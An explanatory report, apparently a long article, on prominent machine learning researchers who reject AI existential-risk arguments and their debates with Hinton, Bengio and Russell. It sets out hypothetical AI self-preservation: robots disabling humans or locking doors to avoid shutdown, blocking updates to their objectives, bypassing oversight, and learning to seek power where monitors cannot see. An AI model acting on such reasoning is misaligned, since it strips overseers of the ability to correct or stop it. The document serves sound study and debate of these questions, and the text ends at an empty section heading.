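# Prominent machine learning researchers who remained unpersuaded by arguments for AI existential risk

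## The researchers, the argument they reject and the terms of the dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its own future. Since 2023, some of the best-known scientists in machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) have said this risk is serious enough to need action now. Other scientists of similar standing have heard the case, sometimes from old colleagues, and think it is wrong. The most prominent are Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell. In this report, "skeptics" are researchers like them who think existential risk from AI is negligible, remote or not worth prioritizing now. "Proponents" are researchers who think the risk is large enough to act on, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart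 Russell.

### Six researchers

The dispute divides longtime collaborators. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, which computer scientists treat as their Nobel Prize, for work on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. According to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), their breakthroughs made such networks "a critical component of computing". GeekWire reported at the time of the award that LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton and had worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s.

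Hinton and Bengio became publicly alarmed in the spring of 2023. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, left Google so that he could speak more freely. In May, O'Brien (2023) reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that Hinton had changed his mind about how well AI systems could reason, and that Bengio was "pretty much aligned" with his concerns. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics a year later, and he has since put the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10% to 20% (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that when the BBC pressed him in September 2026 on a 10% chance within a decade, he called it "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

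Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He explained his change of mind to The Hub, a Canadian outlet that interviewed four researchers before a public debate in June 2023. He said he was persuaded by recent advances, though these were hardly scientific and came only from more computing power and data. In the same series, LeCun said Hinton's view had changed because he used to think human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away and now thought it was perhaps 20. Both accounts attribute the change to a belief about timing rather than a new argument about what a very capable machine would do.

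LeCun had watched the same systems arrive but did not draw that lesson. He told The Hub that the public saw sudden product launches, while researchers had seen the underlying progress two or three years earlier and found it continuous. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, and has since founded his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026) judged in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that by October 2026 he was the only one of the three laureates not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

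Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. He was alarmed before 2023, and his book *Human Compatible*, about keeping control of intelligent machines, came out in 2019. Ng helped launch Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, co-founded the online-course company Coursera and founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI. Mitchell, who studies what machines do and don't understand, holds a chair in complexity at the Santa Fe Institute. She has worked on AI and human cognition for four decades, according to Riley (2026) in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*.

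### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts to sign. The statement declared that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center explained in a preamble that it kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It also wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts shared the concern.

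Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the statement, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day of its release. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted Norvig, the cryptographer and Turing laureate Martin Hellman, and scientists behind the game-playing program AlphaGo and the GPT language models. It also noted that no leaders from Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed.

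The sentence commits its signatories to very little, since it gives no probability, date or mechanism, and no policy beyond "priority". A researcher who thought there was a 1% chance of extinction, half a century away, could have signed it in good conscience. The open letter of March 2023, which Bengio also signed, was more specific and called for AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months.

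That lack of detail helped to gather signatures, but it gave an unconvinced reader nothing to examine. Ng responded a week later in a letter, *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023). He wrote that he respected Bengio and Hinton but admitted that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". The letter ends with a request for someone to explain it to him.

### The argument in four steps

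Proponents do propose a mechanism by which a machine could come to harm people. Bengio summarized it for The Hub when his interviewer said he could not see why a machine would ever want to harm anyone. The account below puts Bengio's points in order and adds detail from other proponents.

1. People build AI systems that are more capable than they are. Bengio did not profess to know when. It might take a few years or it might take decades, and he thought that even 20 years would leave too little time to prepare.

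2. The objectives of these systems are imperfect. Designers give a machine an objective function, the quantity that it works to maximise, and what they manage to write down differs from what they want. Bengio cited results from economics and more than a decade of research on reinforcement learning (training by reward) as evidence that this is hard to avoid. The gap between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want is called misalignment.

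3. Imperfect objectives produce harmful subgoals. A system can achieve almost nothing once someone has switched it off, so staying on is useful to it whatever its final goal. Control over its surroundings is useful too, and its surroundings contain people, whom it may need to please or fool. The claim that very different goals lead an agent to the same subgoals goes by the name of instrumental convergence; Russell's illustration is a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch the coffee.

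4. People fail to correct the system in time. Hinton doubts that humans can keep control of smarter machines by outthinking them. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who argued alongside Bengio in 2023, blamed commercial pressure for the speed at which companies had already dropped precautions such as keeping powerful systems off the internet. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit on societal-scale AI risks, makes a related point in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026): people delegate more and more decisions to AI and hand over power as they do so.

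The last step in the chain is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop the system. Human extinction may then follow as a by-product. Tegmark compared this to humans wiping out species by clearing rainforest for money.

All four steps have to hold. The probability that they do is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where p₁ is the probability of the first step and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the probabilities of each later step given that the earlier ones have happened. If the four numbers are equal, a total of 10% needs about 0.56 for each, and a total of 20% needs about 0.67. So a person can arrive at figures like Hinton's while thinking each step only somewhat more likely than not. A skeptic needs to doubt only one step, but has to doubt it strongly. Someone who accepts three steps as certain and puts the total at one in a thousand must give the remaining step a probability of one in a thousand.

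Proponents also see routes to catastrophe outside this chain, and Tegmark listed two. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, perhaps with a perfectly obedient machine. The second is competition, in which companies, armies and governments that hand decisions to AI beat those that don't, until humans are neither in charge nor needed. When The Hub asked Bengio for his main point, he put malicious or misguided users first. Even a good refutation of step 3 would not address that part of his worry.

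### Where each skeptic gets off

LeCun accepts that step 1 will eventually happen. In June 2023 he said there was "no question" that machines would one day outsmart people, though not for many years (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He doesn't think that large language models, the neural networks that learn to predict text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will get there. He conceded to The Hub that they are "intrinsically unsafe", and that this would matter if scaling them up could reach human-level intelligence. He bet that they would disappear within five years, by mid-2028.

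LeCun mainly rejects step 3. He argued that humans want to dominate one another because evolution made them a social species with a hierarchy, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans have no such desire, he said, and engineers can build machines without it. This is a good answer to the fear of power-hungry robots, but it doesn't quite address step 3 as Bengio states it, where the machine seeks control because control helps with its task, whether or not it wants rank. To answer that version, LeCun needs a design that keeps such subgoals out. He believes he has one in objective-driven AI, in which a system uses a world model (a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's actions) to plan actions that minimise explicit costs, some of them fixed as safety guardrails. He told The Hub that nobody had built it yet, so nobody knew whether it worked.

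He also disputes step 4. He says that superhuman AI won't appear suddenly, and that engineers will first build weaker systems, run them in isolation, improve them gradually and abandon the project if it proves unsafe.

It is harder to identify which step Ng rejects. In 2023 he disputed no particular step, but could not see how AI would lead to existential catastrophe. By October 2026 he was rejecting step 4. In remarks that appear in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he said that nobody controls airplanes perfectly, but that engineers made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and that AI is in the middle of the same process. He thereby concedes that control starts out imperfect. His comparison also depends on people being left to study each failure, as engineers were after every plane crash, and proponents deny that this holds for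 advanced AI. Whether failures will stay small enough to learn from seems to be a crux here, meaning a belief whose reversal would change a person's conclusion.

Mitchell rejects the argument earliest, at step 1, at least for any future she is willing to discuss. She told The Hub in 2023 that current systems "have no agency of their own" and no desires. In her view, they learn passively from language, while people learn by acting on the world from infancy, and much of what people learn that way is never written down. Asked about 500 years from now, she said that she couldn't possibly answer. Her fallback objection, at step 4, is that complex societies are fragile but also resilient, with layers of institutions and technology that would absorb a shock. Her remark about agency described the systems of mid-2023, before companies used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions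 themselves) to negotiate contracts and answer email. Her position is therefore the most vulnerable of the three to later events, though a system can take actions without having desires in her sense.

### Four different claims

"The risk is overblown" can mean at least four things, and the skeptics don't always mark which one they are making.

It can mean that the risk is zero. Hardly any researcher explicitly defends this. Ng comes close when he says that technology "just doesn't work that way", and in September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" in a television interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*. Forlini writes that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about extinction, but this describes his attitude and doesn't estimate the probability. The "zero concerns" in her headline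 refers, in the body of the article, to his view of recent incidents with AI agents.

A second claim is that the risk is small. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that the threat "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone attempting to cause extinction would face significant constraints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Vermeer regards numerical extinction forecasts as prophecies resting on untestable assumptions. This is a fair criticism of proponents' estimates, but it applies equally to confident estimates near zero. A small risk could also still deserve priority, since people insure against unlikely losses when the losses are big enough.

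Some researchers argue that the risk is far off. LeCun's favourite comparison is that asking today how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Anyone who argues this way is no longer claiming that the risk is zero. Bengio accepts for the sake of argument that the risk is distant, but points to climate change, where decades of warning produced little action.

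The last claim is that talking about extinction does harm. On the day of the May 2023 statement, the linguist Emily Bender called such talk a distraction from data theft, energy use and bias, Goudarzi reported. Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the architecture behind today's language models, told O'Brien that it hurt practical policy work. Ng adds that it aids regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. He thinks they use fear to get free, openly published models restricted. Mitchell worries that the talk could deprive humanity of some of AI's benefits, and LeCun worries that it terrifies the public.

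Any of this could be true even if the risk is high, since a sound warning can still serve the business of the person who gives it. Hinton, by contrast, said at the conference Egan covered that companies investing in AI have a vested interest in saying it won't go rogue. Evidence about lobbying and public attention is relevant to the fourth claim but hardly to the first three. A proponent who answers "it's a distraction" with an account of instrumental convergence has therefore changed the subject, as has a skeptic who answers instrumental convergence with "it's marketing".

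### Which exchanges, and who is missing

The exchanges in the following sections are on the public record, and in most of them a named skeptic answers a named proponent, so readers can check who said what and whether anyone replied. This selection leaves out many researchers. In his 2023 letter, Ng cites the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, who holds that the field has a "large, quiet majority" working on useful software and unmoved by talk of extinction. Manning may well be right, but there is no record of what those researchers would say in a debate. Private conversations are also missing, and researchers may find it easiest to concede points there, without an audience judging who won.

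This report includes LeCun, Ng and Mitchell because they stayed unpersuaded, so their cases can help explain how the argument fails with a particular person but can't show how often it fails. Measuring that would also require counting people who changed their minds, including Hinton and Bengio, two of the three laureates.

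## The 2019 Facebook thread on whether machines would resist being switched off

Nearly four years before the extinction statement, LeCun, Russell and Bengio argued about step 3, the step from an imperfect objective to harmful subgoals, in public comments under a Facebook post. On 26 September 2019 Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short essay by LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. LeCun posted a link, and within a few comments Russell had called his position mathematically mistaken. The comments survive in a transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

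### The essay

LeCun and Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, an argument LeCun repeated in 2023. They wrote that intelligence doesn't create this drive any more than horns do. They reasoned that AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct, so the systems' intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

The two authors cited Asian elephants, whose females live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies while the males fight over mates, as evidence that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They took other dangers seriously, including AI weapons, lost jobs and the "unknown unknowns" of any new technology.

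Proponents agree with much of this. The claim that intelligence can serve any goal is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists among the premises of the case for catastrophic risk. If intelligence doesn't come with any particular goal, it doesn't come with concern for people either. The essay is also right that machines lack one source of a survival drive, but that leaves open whether they might acquire such a drive another way.

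In 2012, Bostrom defined an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations. This implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. Tarsney traces the idea, known as instrumental convergence, to Bostrom and to Steve Omohundro, who wrote about it in 2008. The values usually proposed as convergent are staying in operation, keeping one's final goals from being changed, acquiring resources and information, becoming more intelligent and keeping options open.

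### The coffee robot

A commenter named Elliot Olds told LeCun that a capable AI instructed to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown "unless we do something special to counteract this", because shutdown would stop it from making money. Olds said he had never seen LeCun address the point directly.

Russell then gave his example as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each and collects rewards. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no built-in hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

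Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability 0.1. The robot's expected value is 0.9 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it disables the human, so it disables the human. Reducing the chance of being switched off to one in a million doesn't change this, because 1 is still greater than 0.999999.

Bengio asked LeCun to respond. LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well, and complained that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair for supposedly missing it. In his view it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He made five replies:

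1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and you can turn it off.
2. Only an unbelievably stupid designer would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Only an incompetent one would leave out a mechanism for adding new terms when unexpected bad behaviour appears. Humans have education and laws for this.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
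5. A second machine, built solely to neutralise the first, will win every time if it has similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The first reply is correct for the coffee robot, but it doesn't apply to Olds's stock trader, whose task never ends. Even the coffee robot has an incentive to resist being switched off until it delivers the coffee.

The second reply is that the designer can subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for disabling the human. With a penalty of 0.2, disabling the human yields 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is less than 0.9, so the robot leaves the human alone. Any penalty above 0.1 has the same effect. LeCun compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

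Zador questioned a different assumption, that switching off the human is optimal. He argued that unless the robot is omnipotent, people may retaliate, or may have built "protector robots" to stop other robots killing humans. If an attempt to disable the human fails 20% of the time, and failure means no coffee, the attempt is worth only 0.8, so the robot again does better to leave the human alone. The same is true for any chance of failure above 0.1.

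One formula covers both replies. Let V be the value of the task, p the chance that the human switches the robot off, q the chance that an attempt to disable the human fails, and c the penalty for disabling. Leaving the human alone has an expected value of (1 − p)V, and disabling the human has an expected value of (1 − q)V − c. The robot therefore does better by disabling the human when c < (p − q)V. LeCun wants a larger c, and Zador thinks q is already large. Zador's argument is weakest for the machines that worry Russell most, since a more capable robot fails less often. The penalty needed also grows with the value of the task. If p is 0.1 and the attempt can't fail, a penalty of 0.2 is enough when the task is worth 1, but the penalty must exceed 10 when the task is worth 100.

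Anticipating the objection about very capable robots, Zador wrote that an omnipotent robot would have endless ways to survive without killing anyone, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that he was also trying to avoid a robot that nobody could ever switch off. Zador's example made human extinction less likely by accepting that people would lose control of the robot.

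### The forgotten route

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, took a position between the two camps. She thought it would be odd to build a coffee-fetching robot that is able to kill without also giving it priorities that put a human life above coffee, and she asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values. But she called value alignment (getting a machine to pursue what people value) fundamental and said it was "not easy, and still a research challenge", whereas LeCun's talk of brakes makes it sound like a routine part of the job.

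Richard Mallah replied that Russell of course favours aligned machines. The difficulty, Mallah said, is that an objective needs too many caveats for anyone to write them all in, and companies have strong reasons to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Russell answered Rossi's question more bluntly, saying that building machines that aren't aligned with our values is "what we are doing, all the time". He said that the field, including his own textbook, assumes that the objective is fixed and known, and he saw no hope of working out the right one in advance and installing it.

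The coffee robot example shows why a list of penalties is fragile. The designer might penalise pressing the button but overlook the kitchen door, which the robot can lock behind itself.

| Situation | Robot leaves the human alone | Robot interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's original example | 0.9 | 1 |
| Penalty of 0.2 for pressing the button | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Attempt fails 20% of the time | 0.9 | 0.8 |
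| Penalty of 0.2 on the button, none on locking the door | 0.9 | 1, by locking the door |

The robot locks the door because doing so maximises its objective and the designer forgot to penalise it. It has no malice towards the designer. A more capable machine can find more of these loopholes. If there are 100 of them and the designer has an independent 99% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

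LeCun is right that a term in the objective removes a machine's incentive to cause a known danger. But Russell is right that removing incentives one at a time isn't enough when the dangers are open-ended and the machine can search through them better than its designer can. Russell's toy example proves less than his tone suggested, since it has only one dangerous action and a designer who did nothing about it. LeCun's reply also proves less than his tone suggested, because he never showed how to write the safeguard for a machine that can do more than press one button.

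Designers don't have to work from a list, though. In his doctoral thesis, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) formalised the problem of avoiding side effects, which offers a way to measure how much an agent has changed the world without naming each harm. Later work also lends some support to Rossi's suggestion that the robot should understand priorities. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Using a scenario from Russell, he then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This answers the crudest version of Russell's worry, in which the machine takes a badly worded instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about how a system would act, because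 a system can state the right priority in conversation and still act on another.

### Russell's own safeguard

Russell had proposed his own remedy three years before the thread, as a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the paper, a robot can act at once and bypass human oversight, propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain how good its proposed action would be.

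Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 90% chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9. The robot leaves the switch alone because being stopped would give it information about what the human wants.

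That incentive depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the human decides wrongly a tenth of the time, waiting is worth 0.81 − 0.02 = 0.79, which is still more than 0.7. But if the robot becomes 99% sure that its action is good, acting at once is worth 0.97 and waiting only about 0.89, so it bypasses her. A completely certain robot compares 1 with 0.9, as in the coffee example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result, that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

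Russell was therefore also proposing to solve the problem through design. He and LeCun disagreed about whether ordinary AI engineering, with its fixed objectives, could do this by adding a few terms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a cost for disabling the switch, which is essentially LeCun's second reply, but only as a complication for future work. Nobody in the thread compared the two approaches, though a comparison would have been useful.

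### Bengio's summary and the 99.9%

Bengio, acting more or less as moderator, then summed up the debate. LeCun and Zador held that humans would be stupid to build in an urge to dominate. Russell answered that dangerous behaviour could arise without such an urge, because of imperfect objectives and the subgoals they produce. LeCun and Zador said that engineers would program in protections, but Russell feared that a powerful enough system would always find a gap in those protections to exploit, much as powerful corporations often act legally but immorally.

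Bengio thought the main question was whether people can handle misalignment. He wasn't sure they could, though he thought it reasonable to expect that they would in future. He suggested that the two sides might be talking past each other because LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept even the remaining risk.

If Bengio was right, no argument about coffee robots could have settled the disagreement, because two people can agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do. A 0.1% chance of killing nearly eight billion people means almost eight million expected deaths. But LeCun never adopted Bengio's 99.9% figure, and neither he nor Zador gave a figure of his own. LeCun said only that he didn't see a "high risk" of building existential threats by accident, which is compatible with both 0.1% and 5%.

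Bengio also raised misuse, which he would rank as his top worry in 2023. He asked how anyone could guarantee that no stupid or greedy person would unleash a dangerous system. LeCun thought misaligned corporations and governments were a more immediate threat than AI.

Zador agreed with much of the summary but refined his objection. He compared the problem to finding two numbers that add up to 4. A coffee robot that kills is like the answer 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural solution. He suggested that people think of killing first because humans so often resort to it. His point about which solution a robot would find is reasonable, but it has the same weakness as the force field, because many of the gentler solutions still leave the human unable to switch the robot off.

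### Are safeguards easy to add?

LeCun argued more broadly that people have been correcting misaligned objectives for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws give adults and companies reasons not to steal. He thought machines should be easier to correct because engineers can modify their objectives directly. He wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that handlers could teach a machine good behaviour without reprogramming it. He later built this idea into a full design. He expected mistakes and compared them to early jetliners losing their wings.

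LeCun cited his own employer, Facebook, as an example of correction. It had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point. In his view, Facebook had stopped because it was using the wrong objective, which it had put into a system connected to billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because a bad side effect had emerged and people had fixed it.

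The example supports each of them on a different question. It is good evidence that competent engineers install bad objectives in powerful systems, which LeCun had treated as almost unthinkable in his second reply. It also shows that engineers can notice the error and fix it. But Facebook's ranking software had no way to prevent the fix, so the example isn't evidence of what would happen with a system that could.

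LeCun's third reply relied on people being able to add new terms to a machine's objective, but keeping one's goals unchanged is itself on the list of convergent subgoals. If there's a 0.1 chance that the owner will reprogram the coffee robot to make tea before it reaches the kitchen, the robot's chance of success is again 0.9 if it allows the update and 1 if it blocks it, so its current objective favours blocking it. A designer can penalise blocking updates too, but then the update mechanism needs its own safeguard and can't serve as the backup for the others.

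Training the objective by feedback has a further weakness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that watching for power-seeking and punishing it may teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is looking, because power-seeking often leads to useful results, which trainers reward. Whether this happens depends on how well the trainers can see what the system is doing. Calling LeCun's safeguards "easy" is too strong, although none of this shows that they are impossible.

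### Would a specialised defender always win?

LeCun's fifth reply was the boldest: a specialised machine could neutralise a rogue general one if both had "similar amounts of computing resources". Specialised machines do beat general ones at many narrow tasks, but neutralising a rogue general system isn't obviously a narrow task. The defender has to anticipate whatever the other machine might try, so it may need much of the same breadth. His condition also assumes that the rogue machine hasn't acquired more resources, which is one of the subgoals people fear it would pursue.

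It is also unclear who would make sure that the defender behaves. Russell called the protector robots "terrifying" and remarked that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took him to mean that the defenders would be armed and could be misaligned themselves. LeCun answered that he had in mind police with jurisdiction over AI systems only. His answer describes the defender's purpose, but not how to build one that stays within its jurisdiction.

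Bengio conceded that engineers have much more control over machines than over people, but he still couldn't rule out a future system clever enough to foil attempts to give it a safe objective. LeCun replied that, in that case, people could build a similarly powerful AI to set the objective, "[s]ort of like the discriminator in GANs". A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of competing neural networks. The generator produces fakes, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real examples.

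Bengio, who knew this technique well, replied that discriminators tend to be biased, as do the "critics" of reinforcement learning, networks that learn to estimate how well an agent is doing. Engineers therefore use a critic as a baseline to make training less noisy, and don't let it define the goal. If they freeze a discriminator and keep optimising the generator against it, the generator converges on a single type of output, because a strong optimiser exploits whatever errors its evaluator makes.

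This is the best technical exchange in the thread, and Bengio has the stronger argument. LeCun could say that his overseer would keep learning, as the discriminator does in a working GAN. But the discriminator learns from its failures, and it can fail millions of times because a bad picture harms nobody. An overseer for a dangerous machine might have to learn from far fewer failures. Bengio concluded only that much more research was needed and that it was not too early to begin.

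LeCun wrote that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". The AI systems of 2019 were trained in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective, so they couldn't invent new ways to pursue it. Russell answered that people could see that a fixed objective would be a problem without knowing how a future system would achieve it.

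### Where the thread ended

Near the end of the thread, LeCun listed the points he thought everyone accepted. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and do so whenever bad effects emerge. There should also be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction. He suggested that they disagreed about the risk of inadvertently producing systems with "badly-designed and (somehow) un-modifiable objectives" powerful enough to threaten humanity.

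That is a fair statement of the disagreement, which centers on the bracketed word "somehow." Russell's explanation for "somehow" is instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from changing it. LeCun thought designers would anticipate this.

In the final comment, Bengio wrote that when only weak humans made mistakes, the damage was limited and local. He argued that more powerful agents find it easier to exploit a flawed objective, and that the damage might grow until it threatened the whole of society, with little time or warning to react. LeCun needed to answer this argument most, because his whole approach depends on correcting errors as they appear, but the transcript contains no reply from him.

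### What the theorems added

Alex Turner had spent that summer trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists, and he later wrote that he had never wished more to be months ahead in his research than on the day of the thread. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites LeCun and Zador in its opening paragraph among those who suspect that the worry comes from treating machines as if they were human. The paper argues that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment.

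Suppose, as a simplified case, that an agent can settle permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is "off". If ten different rewards are assigned to the states in every possible order, "off" gets the highest reward in a tenth of the orders. In the other nine-tenths, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved much more general versions of this result. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the average value an agent can obtain across many reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the off state has a power of 1/2, and an agent free to choose between two states has a power of 2/3.

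Their results cover optimal agents in finite environments. The authors concede that designers try to specify good rewards rather than picking them at random. They also say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking, in their sense, leads an agent to disempower others. LeCun could accept every theorem and still ask his question about the brakes. Turner's thesis extended the results to many suboptimal decision procedures, but it doesn't answer LeCun's question either.

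Thorstad argues that even if power would be useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other things too. He also challenges the counting argument by imagining that the single off state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep forever but never leave. By the same counting, most agents should now choose Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to fix. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard counting sheep forever as much the same as being off, then the number of available states isn't a good guide to what agents will do.

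I think this objection, or one like it, is what LeCun needed in 2019.

It puts the burden on Russell's side to say which goals a trained machine is likely to have, whereas LeCun had mostly insisted that designers wouldn't be so stupid. Tarsney takes a position between the two camps. He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may predict little, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, but Zador's threat of retaliation matters least for those agents.

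Turner reviewed the thread more than a year later and called it "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have specified an environment and their beliefs about the agent's likely objective, then argued about how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it. He was promoting his own framework, and has since found its focus on optimal agents misleading. But his diagnosis fits the exchange between Russell, who had constructed an example in which the probability was 1, and LeCun, who kept replying that nobody would build such a system. Zador came closest to Turner's question when he guessed that killing all humans would be optimal in almost no scenarios, though he gave no way to check the guess.

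Turner also didn't think that anyone had significantly changed their mind, and the transcript supports this. Zador came closest when he agreed that value alignment is important and unsolved, but in the same comment he called the focus on killer robots a distraction from much more serious issues.

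## LeCun's account of intelligence and safe design, and his 2026 exchange with Bengio

In the 2019 thread, LeCun said it was pointless to argue about dangerous autonomous machines until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for one. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a design for an autonomous machine that learns mainly by watching, predicts what its actions will do and plans accordingly. He took almost all of the ideas from earlier work and claimed credit only for combining them. Much of his confidence about existential risk depends on this design, because he expects the machines that eventually match people to work roughly this way and thinks engineers can build the safeguards into them.

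### Intelligence as a set of skills

LeCun thinks that intelligence is a collection of skills and that the human collection is quite specialised. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he discusses why he dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He says evolution gave people what helped them survive, and a $30 gadget can beat them at chess. He prefers "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI), which he pronounces like the French word for friend, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

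He nonetheless told Manyika there was "no question" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. The dispute over "general" is therefore mostly about terminology. Proponents of the risk arguments would worry about a machine that outdoes people at programming, persuasion and planning, whether or not anyone called it general.

LeCun does not count a desire to rule among the skills that make up intelligence. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he adds to his argument about orangutans that the most intelligent humans mostly aren't the ones who want to be leaders.

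LeCun thinks the skills do require a world model. He compares a good one to a scientific theory, which works by discarding detail. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. He wants machines to learn similarly abstract representations and make predictions within them, a method he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. An observer can predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, but not where the cook's hands will be at each millisecond.

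Language models predict text one word at a time, which works because a dictionary is finite and a model can give every possible next word a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and LeCun concludes that the method won't extend to the physical world, where he thinks people get most of their common sense. He also objects that a pure language model produces an answer without searching through alternatives and comparing them against a goal. In 2022 he called specifying a goal in such a model on the fly "essentially impossible".

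### A machine that plans against costs

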